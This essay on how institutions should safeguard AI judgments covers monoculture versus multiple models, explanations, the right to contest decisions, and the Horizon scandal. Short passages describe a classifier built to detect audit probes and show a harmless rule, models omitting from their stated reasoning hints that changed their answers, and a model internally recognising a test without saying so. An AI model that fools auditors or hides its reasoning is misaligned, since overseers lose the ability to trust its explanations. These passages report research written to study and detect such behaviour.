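No institution can protect every AI judgment equally. It can rank them by the harm they do if wrong, the cost of reversing them and whether an independent check exists. A simple formula connects the three:

total harm ≈ harm per month × (months until someone notices + months until the correction takes effect).

An independent check shortens the time until someone notices an error. How long the correction then takes depends largely on how hard the judgment is to reverse, including the work of restoring any skills that staff have lost. Suppose a wrong score costs a claimant €100 a month. If the office takes a year to notice the error and another year to correct it, the claimant loses €2,400. A check that finds the error after one month reduces the loss to €1,300, even if the correction is no faster. Harm that no later payment can repair, such as the loss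 of a home, must be counted separately.

| AI judgment | Harm if wrong | Cost of reversal | Independent check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter hides a message | Usually small | One click | The recipient can look in the spam folder | Low |
| Benefit-fraud score leads to a penalty | Debt, lost income, a damaged record | Months or years of appeals, plus repair of linked files | Payroll records and interviews, if someone seeks them | High |
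| AI-written history entry contains an error | Small for most readers, serious for some people it describes | Low for the entry, high for its copies | Documents for facts, none for emphasis | Medium |

The spam filter needs little more than a visible folder and a button to restore messages. If it deletes messages without showing them to anyone, no one can check its decisions, and the owner should rank it higher.

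The fraud score comes first because its errors are harmful and can outlast the software. An independent check is often available, so the most useful protection is to require one before the penalty takes effect. If no one corrects it, a wrong finding may last for years, but a court or legislature can still overturn it.

The history entry is harder to classify. A wrong date for a medieval battle hurts almost no one, but it could last indefinitely because no appeal or contract renewal will prompt a review. A false statement about a living historian's testimony can damage their career. The publisher should check entries about living people first and link every factual claim to a document so that readers can find errors later. For disputed interpretations, it can name the historians who disagree instead of presenting one account as settled.

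These priorities change when a system is put to a new use. If an employer started rejecting job applications because a spam filter had scored them badly, the applicants would never see the spam folder, and the filter would need much the same protection as the fraud score.

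## Choosing between one shared model and several

Once an institution knows which AI judgments most need protection, it has to decide whether to use one model for all decisions of the same kind. Researchers call using a single model a *monoculture*, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In a *polyculture*, different decisions use different models. A single model costs less to buy and audit, and it treats similar cases alike, but it repeats any mistake about a person everywhere it is used.

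### How the best model can leave everyone worse off

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers can end up with worse staff if they all choose the most accurate hiring algorithm than if each keeps its own, less accurate one.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, worth 10, 1 and 0 points to an employer. A coin toss decides which firm picks first. Each firm has its own algorithm, which ranks the candidates correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order otherwise. The two algorithms make errors independently. Either firm can instead use a shared algorithm that is right 90% of the time.

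| Algorithms in use | Chance that either firm hires the best candidate | Average gain per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own | 96% | 5.14 |
| One shared, one own | 98% | 5.77 with the shared algorithm, 4.77 with its own |
| Both use the shared one | 90% | 5.00 |

Each firm gains by switching to the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But once both have switched, each gets 5.00 points, down from 5.14. With separate algorithms, the firms miss the best candidate only if both algorithms fail, which happens 4% of the time. The shared algorithm fails less often than either separate one, but when it fails, both firms miss the best candidate.

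The loss disappears if the shared algorithm is accurate enough. If it were right 95% of the time, for example, both firms would do better by sharing it. Hedden and Raghavan note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the 2021 result shows only a modest loss, and only under particular conditions.

Other critics worry more about the candidates. In 2022, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman warned of "algorithmic leviathans" that could shut a person out of a whole field of opportunity. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues feared that shared models would give the same people the same bad outcome everywhere and reinforce social hierarchies. An earlier book by Cathy O'Neil describes Kyle Behm, a job applicant rejected by one employer after another. He learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

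### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

Raghavan, who helped start this debate, now thinks that critics have exaggerated the danger. He and the philosopher Brian Hedden reject the objection about exclusion. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether firms share one model or use several. A candidate who comes second at one firm can still be the next firm's first choice, because the first firm has already hired the person above her.

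They illustrate this with candidates A, B and C and two firms that each hire one person. If both firms use one algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C ends up jobless in the two that put C last. If each firm uses its own, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C ends up jobless in two situations:

- Firm 1 ranks A first and Firm 2 ranks B above C, which happens in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C, which happens in another 6.

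That makes 12 pairs out of 36, or one third, as before. This assumes all rankings are equally likely. If every available algorithm would put some group at the very bottom, using a single one is certain to exclude that group, while using several might not. If no algorithm is that biased, using a single one cannot exclude a whole group, but using several can do so by accident. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to think either assumption is more realistic, and add that discrimination is easier to find when every outcome depends on one ranking.

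They also doubt that monoculture locks the same people out year after year. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is jobless again. If the firms had instead shared an algorithm, and it had ranked a different candidate last in the second year, someone else would have been left out.

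Two further objections are that a shared algorithm gives applicants too few ways to improve their prospects and that it makes cheating more tempting because there is only one target. Hedden and Raghavan find that a shared algorithm can also have the opposite effect in each case. With several algorithms, for instance, an applicant may do best by learning to game just one firm's.

Hedden and Raghavan accept two objections to sharing one algorithm, both about information. Several independent algorithms bring more evidence to a decision than one of similar quality. A shared algorithm can also explore too little. If it underrates an option early on, nobody tries that option or discovers the mistake. They prove that when people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one that looks better, those who share all their information are more likely in the long run to misidentify the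 better option than those in separate groups. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection, although many online platforms already experiment on purpose to avoid the problem.

Hedden and Raghavan's remedy is an *ensemble*, a single algorithm that combines the scores of several. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that used the average of all their algorithms' scores hired the best people. Firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worse. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are always practical. Someone has to collect all the data that the separate algorithms would have used, and an ensemble of human hiring managers would need every manager's opinion of every candidate.

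### Decisions that are not about scarce places

The argument about exclusion depends on scarcity. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that every film jury could give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking could leave more actors without a prize. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

A fraud finding resembles a film prize in this respect. A welfare office can accuse any number of claimants, and clearing one does not require it to accuse another. If its staff can investigate only 200 files a month, the reply applies to the choice of files but not to the findings.

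Suppose two fraud models each wrongly flag 5% of innocent claimants, and an office penalises a claimant only if both models flag them. If the models' errors are independent, the office penalises 0.25% of innocent claimants, but if the second model is a copy of the first, it still penalises 5%. Requiring two independent models to agree also lets more fraud through. If each catches 80% of real fraud, both will flag only 64% of it. An appeal in which the same model rereads the file adds no protection.

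### Hodel and West's experiment with 1 to 16 models

Using several models might also slow the decline that occurs when AI trains on AI-generated text. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models, all of which began as identical copies. Hodel and West divided the same collection of Wikipedia text equally among the models in each group, so each model in a group of four trained on a quarter of it.

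Each model then wrote continuations of passages from its share. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, then divided them among the models again as training text for the next round. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted human-written text that was not in the training set.

The single model did best at first because it had learned from all the original text, but it soon deteriorated. The group of 16 started poorly and improved. The group of four had the best average over the whole run. Hodel and West suggest that a model gains little from its own output, while another model's output can contain things it has missed. The advantage of several models over one resembles that of local aggregators over a global one in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

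Variations on the experiment mostly strengthened the result. With models almost three times as large, the single model deteriorated more sharply and the best number of models over ten rounds rose to 16. When 10% of the training text in each round came from the original collection, the single model benefited most, but the best number hardly changed.

The experiment differs greatly from the systems people use. Its main models had about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), whereas Hodel and West put leading commercial models on the order of trillions. In the main version, AI text completely replaced human text after the first round, but on the real web it accumulates alongside human text. The score measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia's wording, not whether its answers are true. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an institution needs four vendors.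 Its more useful warning is that a trial at the time of purchase may come too early to compare the options, since a trial at that stage would have favoured the single model.

### Whether competing models differ enough

Hodel and West made their models different by giving them different text, but AI companies train their models on much of the same text. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, review evidence that models from different families increasingly give similar answers. Studies most consistently attribute this to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. In their own case study on solutions to climate change, Peter and colleagues found that specialised models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives.

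How similar models appear depends heavily on how much agreement the researcher expects by chance. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of questions, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the other half each model is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Each model still scores 80%, but they now agree on 76% of questions, even though neither has influenced the other.

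Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, measured how often 72 language models agreed in their answers to 14,042 questions. Once they allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than expected.

That doesn't prove the models are independent. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, these too seemed unrelated, because the questions they all got wrong just looked hard. The similarity showed only after the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. In a second collection, of 451 mostly open models, models grouped by developer more than by what they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

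When two models misjudge the same claimant, learning why does not help her, but it does help the office choose a remedy. If the models fail together because of how their developers trained them, a model built differently may catch the error. If the case is hard for every model, the office needs better evidence about it.

### A freight market that corrected itself

Strong agreement among models may not last. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. They used small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Given the same list of companies, all three vendors' models favoured the same one on the first day. In the main runs, which used only OpenAI's model, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents made that company their first choice.

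But each company had a limited carrying capacity, and its price rose when demand exceeded it. Agents that the favourite turned away tried other companies, including newcomers without ratings. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that the initial agreement comes from the models, while whether it lasts depends on the market's rules.

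They then tried several changes to the market:

| Version of the market | Share of recent first choices held by the top three companies at the end |
|---|---|
| No change | 46% |
| Agents split among three vendors' models | 41% |
| Each company's remaining capacity on display | 29% |
| Random choice, for comparison | 18% |

Only the display of remaining capacity had a clearly detectable effect, and it roughly doubled the shippers' gains. The researchers ran the mix of vendors only five times, so they could have missed a modest benefit. All the agents also used the same instruction template, which makes this a weak test of systems that different firms design for themselves. Results also differed by vendor, since Claude agents never became as concentrated as the others when they had many companies to choose from.

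If a welfare office's models wrongly flag people with back pay, the office faces no rising price as the errors accumulate. It has to create its own safeguard, for example by limiting how many penalties can take effect before someone has checked a sample of them.

### AI-written peer review

Journals and conferences ask several experts to review each paper because they expect each to notice different things. Some of those experts now have AI write their reviews. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. A detection tool had labelled 21% of them as AI-generated. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which applied its own detector to other reviews, warns that such figures probably understate AI use, because many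 reviewers form their own judgment and have AI polish the text.

Baumann and colleagues also generated new reviews with AI agents. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Among the conference's real reviews, the average human score predicted acceptance better than the average AI score. But that comparison favours the human scores, because the organisers who decided on acceptance had read the human reviews, and because human reviews far outnumbered AI ones.

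The best evidence on what reviewers notice comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which compared published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by models from three vendors. Two criticisms counted as matching if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper.

| Two reviewers of the same paper | Share of pairs of criticisms that matched |
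|---|---|
| Two people | about 3% |
| One person and one AI | about 5% |
| Two AI models from different vendors | about 21% |

The three models may have overlapped partly because they had the same instructions and could make at most five criticisms each. Still, a second vendor's model added much less variety than a second person would have.

One AI reviewer, however, was a useful addition. About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing that any human reviewer had said, and the 45 scientists who assessed them judged most of these correct. Replacing one person with one AI also reduced the variety of criticisms only slightly. Replacing the whole panel reduced it a lot, because three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the criticisms that people had made, although they commented on most of the same parts of the papers.

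Scores alone can mislead a buyer about whether a model judges well and whether several models differ usefully. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), one vendor's model came closer to the average human score than individual human reviewers did, while two others were further away. But *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers use a narrower part of the scale than people, and a reviewer that always gives a middling score will be close to the average even if it notices nothing about the paper. And if one model scores more generously than another, their scores will differ even when they find the same faults.

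Using several vendors may not stop authors from gaming AI review. Baumann and colleagues had AI rewrite 60 papers without any new experiments, at about $0.25 each. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and more scores rose than fell with every OpenAI and Anthropic model they tested as a reviewer.

The organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, chose an arrangement that fits this evidence. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), they added one AI review to at least two human reviews for each paper in the first phase, and the final decision-makers considered all of them.

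### When to buy diversity and how to check that it is real

A second model is most worth adding when a wrong judgment does serious harm and the office will act on disagreement between the models. If two fraud models disagree about a claimant, a caseworker can look at the file before any penalty takes effect. Averaging the two scores hides the disagreement. The office should also run both models on every case, because if it sent some claimants to one model and some to the other, the outcome would depend on which model they got.

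For scarce goods such as places in public housing, using more models mainly changes who gets one. One well-tested model or an ensemble may then be better, since it is easier to check for bias. For questions without a single right answer, such as how to interpret a historical event, a public body has more reason to keep several sources that draw on different material.

Models with different brand names can still make the same errors. A more useful measure, proposed in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), is how often all the models are wrong about the same case. An office can estimate this from files for which investigators have established the correct answer without using the models. Suppose each of two models is wrong on 100 of 1,000 such files. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 10 of the same files. If they are both wrong on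 60, the second model can expose at most 40 of the first one's mistakes. The office should then repeat the count for each type of case, because Jo and colleagues show how easily a mix of simple and difficult cases can distort the overall figure.

The office also needs to know where the models' evidence comes from. Cohen and colleagues show that retraining on the same data can help when an error results from random choices during training. It does not help when the data lacks the necessary evidence. If a group makes up 1 in 1,000 claimants, a random sample of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of including nobody from it, and every model trained on that sample may misjudge the group. Sampling 5,000 cases lowers that chance to below 1%, but training more models on the original 1,000 leaves it at 37%.

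Wrong labels are harder to fix than missing cases, because adding more records of the same kind repeats the mistake. If two vendors train on the records that still label the woman with back pay as a fraud, both models may learn to flag people like her. Before buying the second model, the office should ask what data and underlying model each vendor used, then test both systems on files with legitimate back pay. If both flag these files, a third vendor that uses the same records is unlikely to help. The office would do better to correct the labels and require a check that doesn't depend on them, such as a call to the employer.

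## Giving reasons that can be disputed

A call to the employer would clear the woman who received back pay, but the office has to know there is something to ask about. She knows where the money came from, but she can explain it only if the office tells her that the deposit counted against her.

*Explainability* is the degree to which an institution can give accurate reasons for an AI judgment in terms people can understand. *Contestability* is the degree to which the people affected can dispute the judgment and get it changed. An institution can make a judgment explainable without making it contestable.

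### What a refused claimant needs to know

Suppose she now applies for housing support. A new model scores each application for the risk that it is invalid, and the office refuses any that score 25 points or more. Her wages are €1,100 a month, but she also received €2,400 in back pay during the three months the model uses, so her deposits averaged €1,900 a month.

| What the model counts | Her points | Average applicant's points |
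|---|---|---|
| Average monthly deposits, 1 point per full €100 | 19 | 12 |
| Earlier finding of fraud | 10 | 1 |
| Moved home in the past year | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 14 |

To object, she needs four pieces of information, including the facts the model used and the rule it applied. If she knows which facts it used, she can show that one is false or incomplete, for instance by sending the payslip for the €2,400. Knowing the rule lets her argue that the model breaks the regulation, which in this example assigns back pay to the months when she earned it.

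She also needs to know what would have changed the result. Without the back pay she would have had 24 points, and without the old fraud finding 22, so a successful objection to either would change the result. Proving that she had not moved home would be wasted effort, because it would leave her with 29 points, which is still too many.

Finally, she needs to know *how reliable the system is* for people like her. Suppose investigators checked 1,000 refusals and found 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If 40 of the 1,000 involved a lump sum of wages and 24 of those were wrong, the error rate for such cases is 60%, and she has a good argument that the model should not decide them.

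### Five explanations of the same refusal

| Kind of explanation | What the office gives her | Objection it makes possible | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The points table and the threshold | The model counts back pay wrongly | A justification for the number of points |
| Feature attribution | A list of the facts that raised her score most | One of these facts is false or should not count | Whether correcting it would change the result |
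| Counterfactual | "We would have approved you with average deposits below €1,200" | The deposits figure is wrong | Other changes that would also have been enough |
| A language model's stated reasoning | "Her deposits do not match her declared wages" | The argument overlooks the back pay | Whether this argument produced the refusal |
| Documentation of the whole system | Test results, training data and intended uses | The system is unfit for people with lump sums | Anything about her own case |

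How an attribution ranks the factors in a decision depends on the comparison it uses. By raw points, her deposits matter most (19 against 10 for the fraud finding). Compared with the average applicant, the fraud finding matters most, because it added 9 points more than usual, while the deposits added only 7 more. Both rankings are correct, but she would look for different documents depending on which one she was given.

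Counterfactuals also let the office choose which facts to disclose. If it tells her only about the deposits, she may never learn that it still holds an old finding of fraud against her. An office that uses counterfactuals should list every fact whose removal alone would have reversed the decision.

The readable model supports the widest range of objections, and it need not be less accurate. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that simple models can predict reoffending as well as opaque ones, though they may cost more to develop. For tasks that need a language model, there may be no readable substitute. Documentation of the system is useful in every case, because no applicant can discover the 24 errors in 40 from her own file.

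### Explanations that are untrue to the model

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the output, and only *plausible* if it describes something that could have. LIME, a common method for explaining opaque models, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's record, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. The resulting explanation can be right about one case and wrong about the next. Metikoš and Van Domselaar also describe a "Rashomon effect", in which the same opaque model yields several plausible explanations that contradict each other.

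Someone can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that decided real cases by race. The altered copies that LIME produces look slightly unnatural, so the classifier could recognise them and apply a harmless rule to them instead, which LIME then reported. An auditor who relies on such a method should therefore also run pairs of similar real cases through the system and compare the results.

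A language model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its answer, even if nobody intended this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but the test still works, and a welfare office can adapt it by deleting the old fraud finding from a file and running the assistant again several times. If refusals turn into approvals although the stated reasons never mentioned the finding, those reasons were incomplete.

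### Whether explanations make people more careful

A caseworker also reads the explanation, and it may make her less likely to notice an error. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were (*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, 2021). Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and they did no better with the explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

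Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can help when they make an AI's answer easier to check. Their paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When a maze was hard, people who saw the AI's proposed path marked on it followed wrong answers less often than people who saw only the answer. Tracing a marked path to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze.

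The two results are compatible if an explanation's value depends on how much checking it saves. A caseworker can't trace a fluent paragraph about "inconsistent financial behaviour" to any record, but a link to the €2,400 deposit, with the employer's name beside it, lets her find the mistake in a minute. A maze shows everything needed to check an answer, though, and a benefit file often doesn't, so an office should test its own explanations. It can plant known errors in a sample of files, give explanations to half the caseworkers, and count how many errors each group catches.

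### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability research might eventually provide faithful explanations by examining a model's internal workings, but two leading teams have become less ambitious about explaining everything. Smith (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can solve more directly. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

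The matter is urgent partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An institution that relies on a model's stated reasons should therefore repeat its tests after each upgrade.

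Researchers have made more progress at translating internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's internal state in text, and a third to rebuild that state from the text alone. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so the team confirmed its findings by other methods. Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

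Some researchers are much more optimistic about a full account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the individual neurons of large models are mostly understandable, and that earlier researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In preliminary audits of one open model, about 90% of the units had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls this an important update but sees no proof that researchers will solve interpretability soon.

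Even a complete account of the model's computation would answer only part of the claimant's question. Researchers might trace the refusal to the neurons that respond to large deposits, which would explain what caused her score. But that wouldn't settle whether the regulation allows the office to count back pay, which is a legal question. For now, an office that uses an opaque model can refuse a claim only if a caseworker can write reasons that would justify the refusal without the score.

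### The rights to an explanation in European law

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court found that the customer had a genuine right to an explanation. Metikoš and Van Domselaar point out that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision.

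The ruling makes several of the distinctions above legally important. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so a merely plausible explanation is not enough. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this duty either. Explaining how much the result would have changed with different personal data may meet it, which favours counterfactual explanations. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

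The right covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means, and most public bodies keep a person involved. Metikoš and Van Domselaar conclude that it would apply to a robot judge but not to the AI assistants that courts actually use. But in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an office may still have the duty if a caseworker signs the decisions but nearly always follows the score.

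Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it also covers systems that only assist a human decision-maker. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A person affected by such a decision can ask the body that used the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

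Under the Act's general timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits, but did not list Article 86 among the provisions to be postponed. Under that timetable, a claimant could have a right to an explanation before the office had to keep the technical records needed for a good one. The office might also argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

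### What explanations are for

Neither law specifies how faithful or detailed an explanation has to be. Metikoš and Van Domselaar argue that this depends on why people should be able to contest a decision, and they compare several theories of fair procedure. They write about courts, but the choice between these theories is the same for a welfare office.

One theory is that an office should explain its refusals only if the benefits exceed the costs. Suppose a useful explanation costs €15 and a wrong refusal does €1,000 of harm. If explanations lead to the correction of 2 refusals in 100, they prevent an average of €20 of harm per refusal and are worth providing. If they lead to the correction of only 1 in 100, they prevent €10, and under this theory the office should stop sending them. The claimant whose refusal would have been corrected then loses €1,000 so that everyone else can save a little.

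Rights-based theories rule out that trade-off. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that someone with the law on her side is entitled to win even if society loses overall. Others hold that people deserve a chance to answer the case against them even when the decision is correct. Metikoš and Van Domselaar suggest that a *relational* theory, which treats people in court as social beings, may protect contestation best because it focuses on whether they can use their rights in practice. For example, a claimant can do little with a faithful explanation if it is in technical language and she has ten days to respond and nobody to advise her.

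The main objection is that explanations can make a system look legitimate without making it easier to change. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive a right that most lack the time and expertise to use. An office could send every refused applicant a clear letter, uphold every refusal, and cite the letters as evidence of fairness. Unfaithful explanations are worse, because people use their one appeal to dispute something that hardly affected the result.

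This is a good reason not to count letters as a safeguard, but they are still useful, because the woman with back pay cannot win an appeal about a deposit she has never heard of. An office can check whether its letters help people find errors by having independent reviewers recheck a random sample of refusals. If the reviewers find that 5% are wrong while applicants' objections overturn almost none, either the explanations are not helping people find the errors or the office is not listening when they do.

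### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office prosecuted people who ran its local branches over shortfalls that existed only in its accounting system, Horizon, made by Fujitsu. The branch managers could not explain the shortfalls. According to Biles (2025), in *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence*, the system's failures appear to have led to more than 700 prosecutions for crimes such as theft and false accounting.

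Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who used computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. Parliament repealed it after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it served "no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Since then, courts in England and Wales have been able to presume that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary" (UK government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

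Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to have the evidence needed for that exception without access to the system. A branch manager could prove that she had not stolen the money only by finding the fault that had created the false shortfall, and her accuser and its supplier held the records of faults. She had the figure itself, which is one of the four things an objector needs, but almost no information about how the system had produced it or how often it went wrong.

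The legal presumption's role in causing the convictions is less certain. GoActuary's *On Trusting Technology* includes a statement that, to its writer's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a branch manager. The UK government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and notes that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. But it accepts that a change could help defendants question computer evidence and put more of the burden on whoever supplies it. Horizon is therefore stronger evidence for a duty to disclose than for any particular wording of the presumption.

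Reform has been slow. The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025. On 10 March 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption. The amendment would have required courts to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable, unless nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister, who reportedly preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-time campaigner for the branch managers, said this left the presumption in place. He also cited a letter from the minister showing that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements for computer evidence, and said that their criminal courts still function.

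The follow-up looks modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) includes rules to "encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions" for admitting evidence from computers. Better compliance would help, but requiring the prosecution to prove that its system is reliable would be a much bigger change. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the Lords debate how anyone could contest an error without proper access to the system behind it. New rules should be judged by whether they provide that access.

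AI makes the question harder, because a system can work exactly as designed and still be wrong. A face-matching program that is right 99% of the time has not malfunctioned when it picks out an innocent person. The researchers at Probable Futures therefore consider both section 69 and the presumption outdated, since they come from a time when computer evidence mostly meant records and printed documents. To assess evidence from a probabilistic system, a court needs to know the system's error rate in cases like the one before it.

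Police in England and Wales may soon also use AI to decide which evidence a defendant's lawyers hear about. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announces plans to legislate for AI review of case material. The average fraud case now contains more than 4 million documents, too many for any human team to read closely, so some automation is hard to avoid. But Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out that software searching for words like "fraud" and "scheme" could pass over an ordinary-looking email that helps the defence. The defendant cannot object that a document was left out if she does not know it exists. Prosecutors could give her lawyers the search instructions and a random sample of the documents the software rejected. If the sample contains even one email that helps her, she has grounds to demand a wider search.

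## Appeals that correct the system as well as the case

A defence lawyer who finds a missing email still needs a judge who will consider it. Likewise, the woman with back pay may learn that her €2,400 deposit counted against her, but she needs someone who will look at her payslip and can reverse the refusal. If the office then pays her without changing how its model counts back pay, the next applicant in her position will be refused too.

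### The steps of an appeal

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes Lyons and colleagues' model of the procedure for contesting a decision. Five steps follow the decision: notice of the decision, notice of the right to object, an explanation, a way to lodge the objection, and the review. If a fifth of the remaining people drop out at each step, only about a third get a review.

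The notice has to tell the claimant that the office refused her claim, that it used software in the decision, and where she can appeal. She then needs all the evidence in her file, including the old fraud finding. The same article argues that the burden of proof should fall on whoever operates the system. In her case, the office would have to show that the regulation lets it count back pay.

The time limit for an appeal should run from the day the claimant receives her file. If she has 30 days from the date of the decision letter and the office takes 25 to send her the evidence, she has only five days to find an adviser and write an appeal. The office needs a deadline too, with a consequence for missing it, such as having to pay her provisionally.

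The appeal should also suspend the decision where the harm would be hard to repair. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, points out that the US Supreme Court's 1970 ruling in *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires notice and a hearing before the government cuts off welfare benefits. It also recounts how Indiana's automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, in 2009 because she had missed an appointment while in hospital, and how she won her appeal the day after she died.

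Suspending a decision during an appeal costs money, because the office keeps paying people who go on to lose. Suppose an appeal takes three months, the benefit is €500 a month and half of appeals succeed. Then for each person the office overpays by €1,500, another is spared three months without money she was owed. The office can absorb or recover €1,500 far more easily than she can do without it.

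The reviewer must have the power to overrule the system, and should not be the person who made the first decision or someone whose targets depend on upholding it. Institutions most easily leave out the last step: someone has to record why each appeal succeeded, and whoever controls the criterion has to, by a set date, either change it or give reasons for keeping it that a higher body can examine.

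### How 100 successful appeals can correct 2,452 errors

Suppose an office refuses 100,000 people a year, 5,000 of them wrongly. If 4% of those 5,000 people appeal and half of their 200 appeals succeed, the office corrects 100 errors, or 2% of its errors. The other 4,900 people remain wrongly refused, although a 50% success rate may look reassuring in an annual report.

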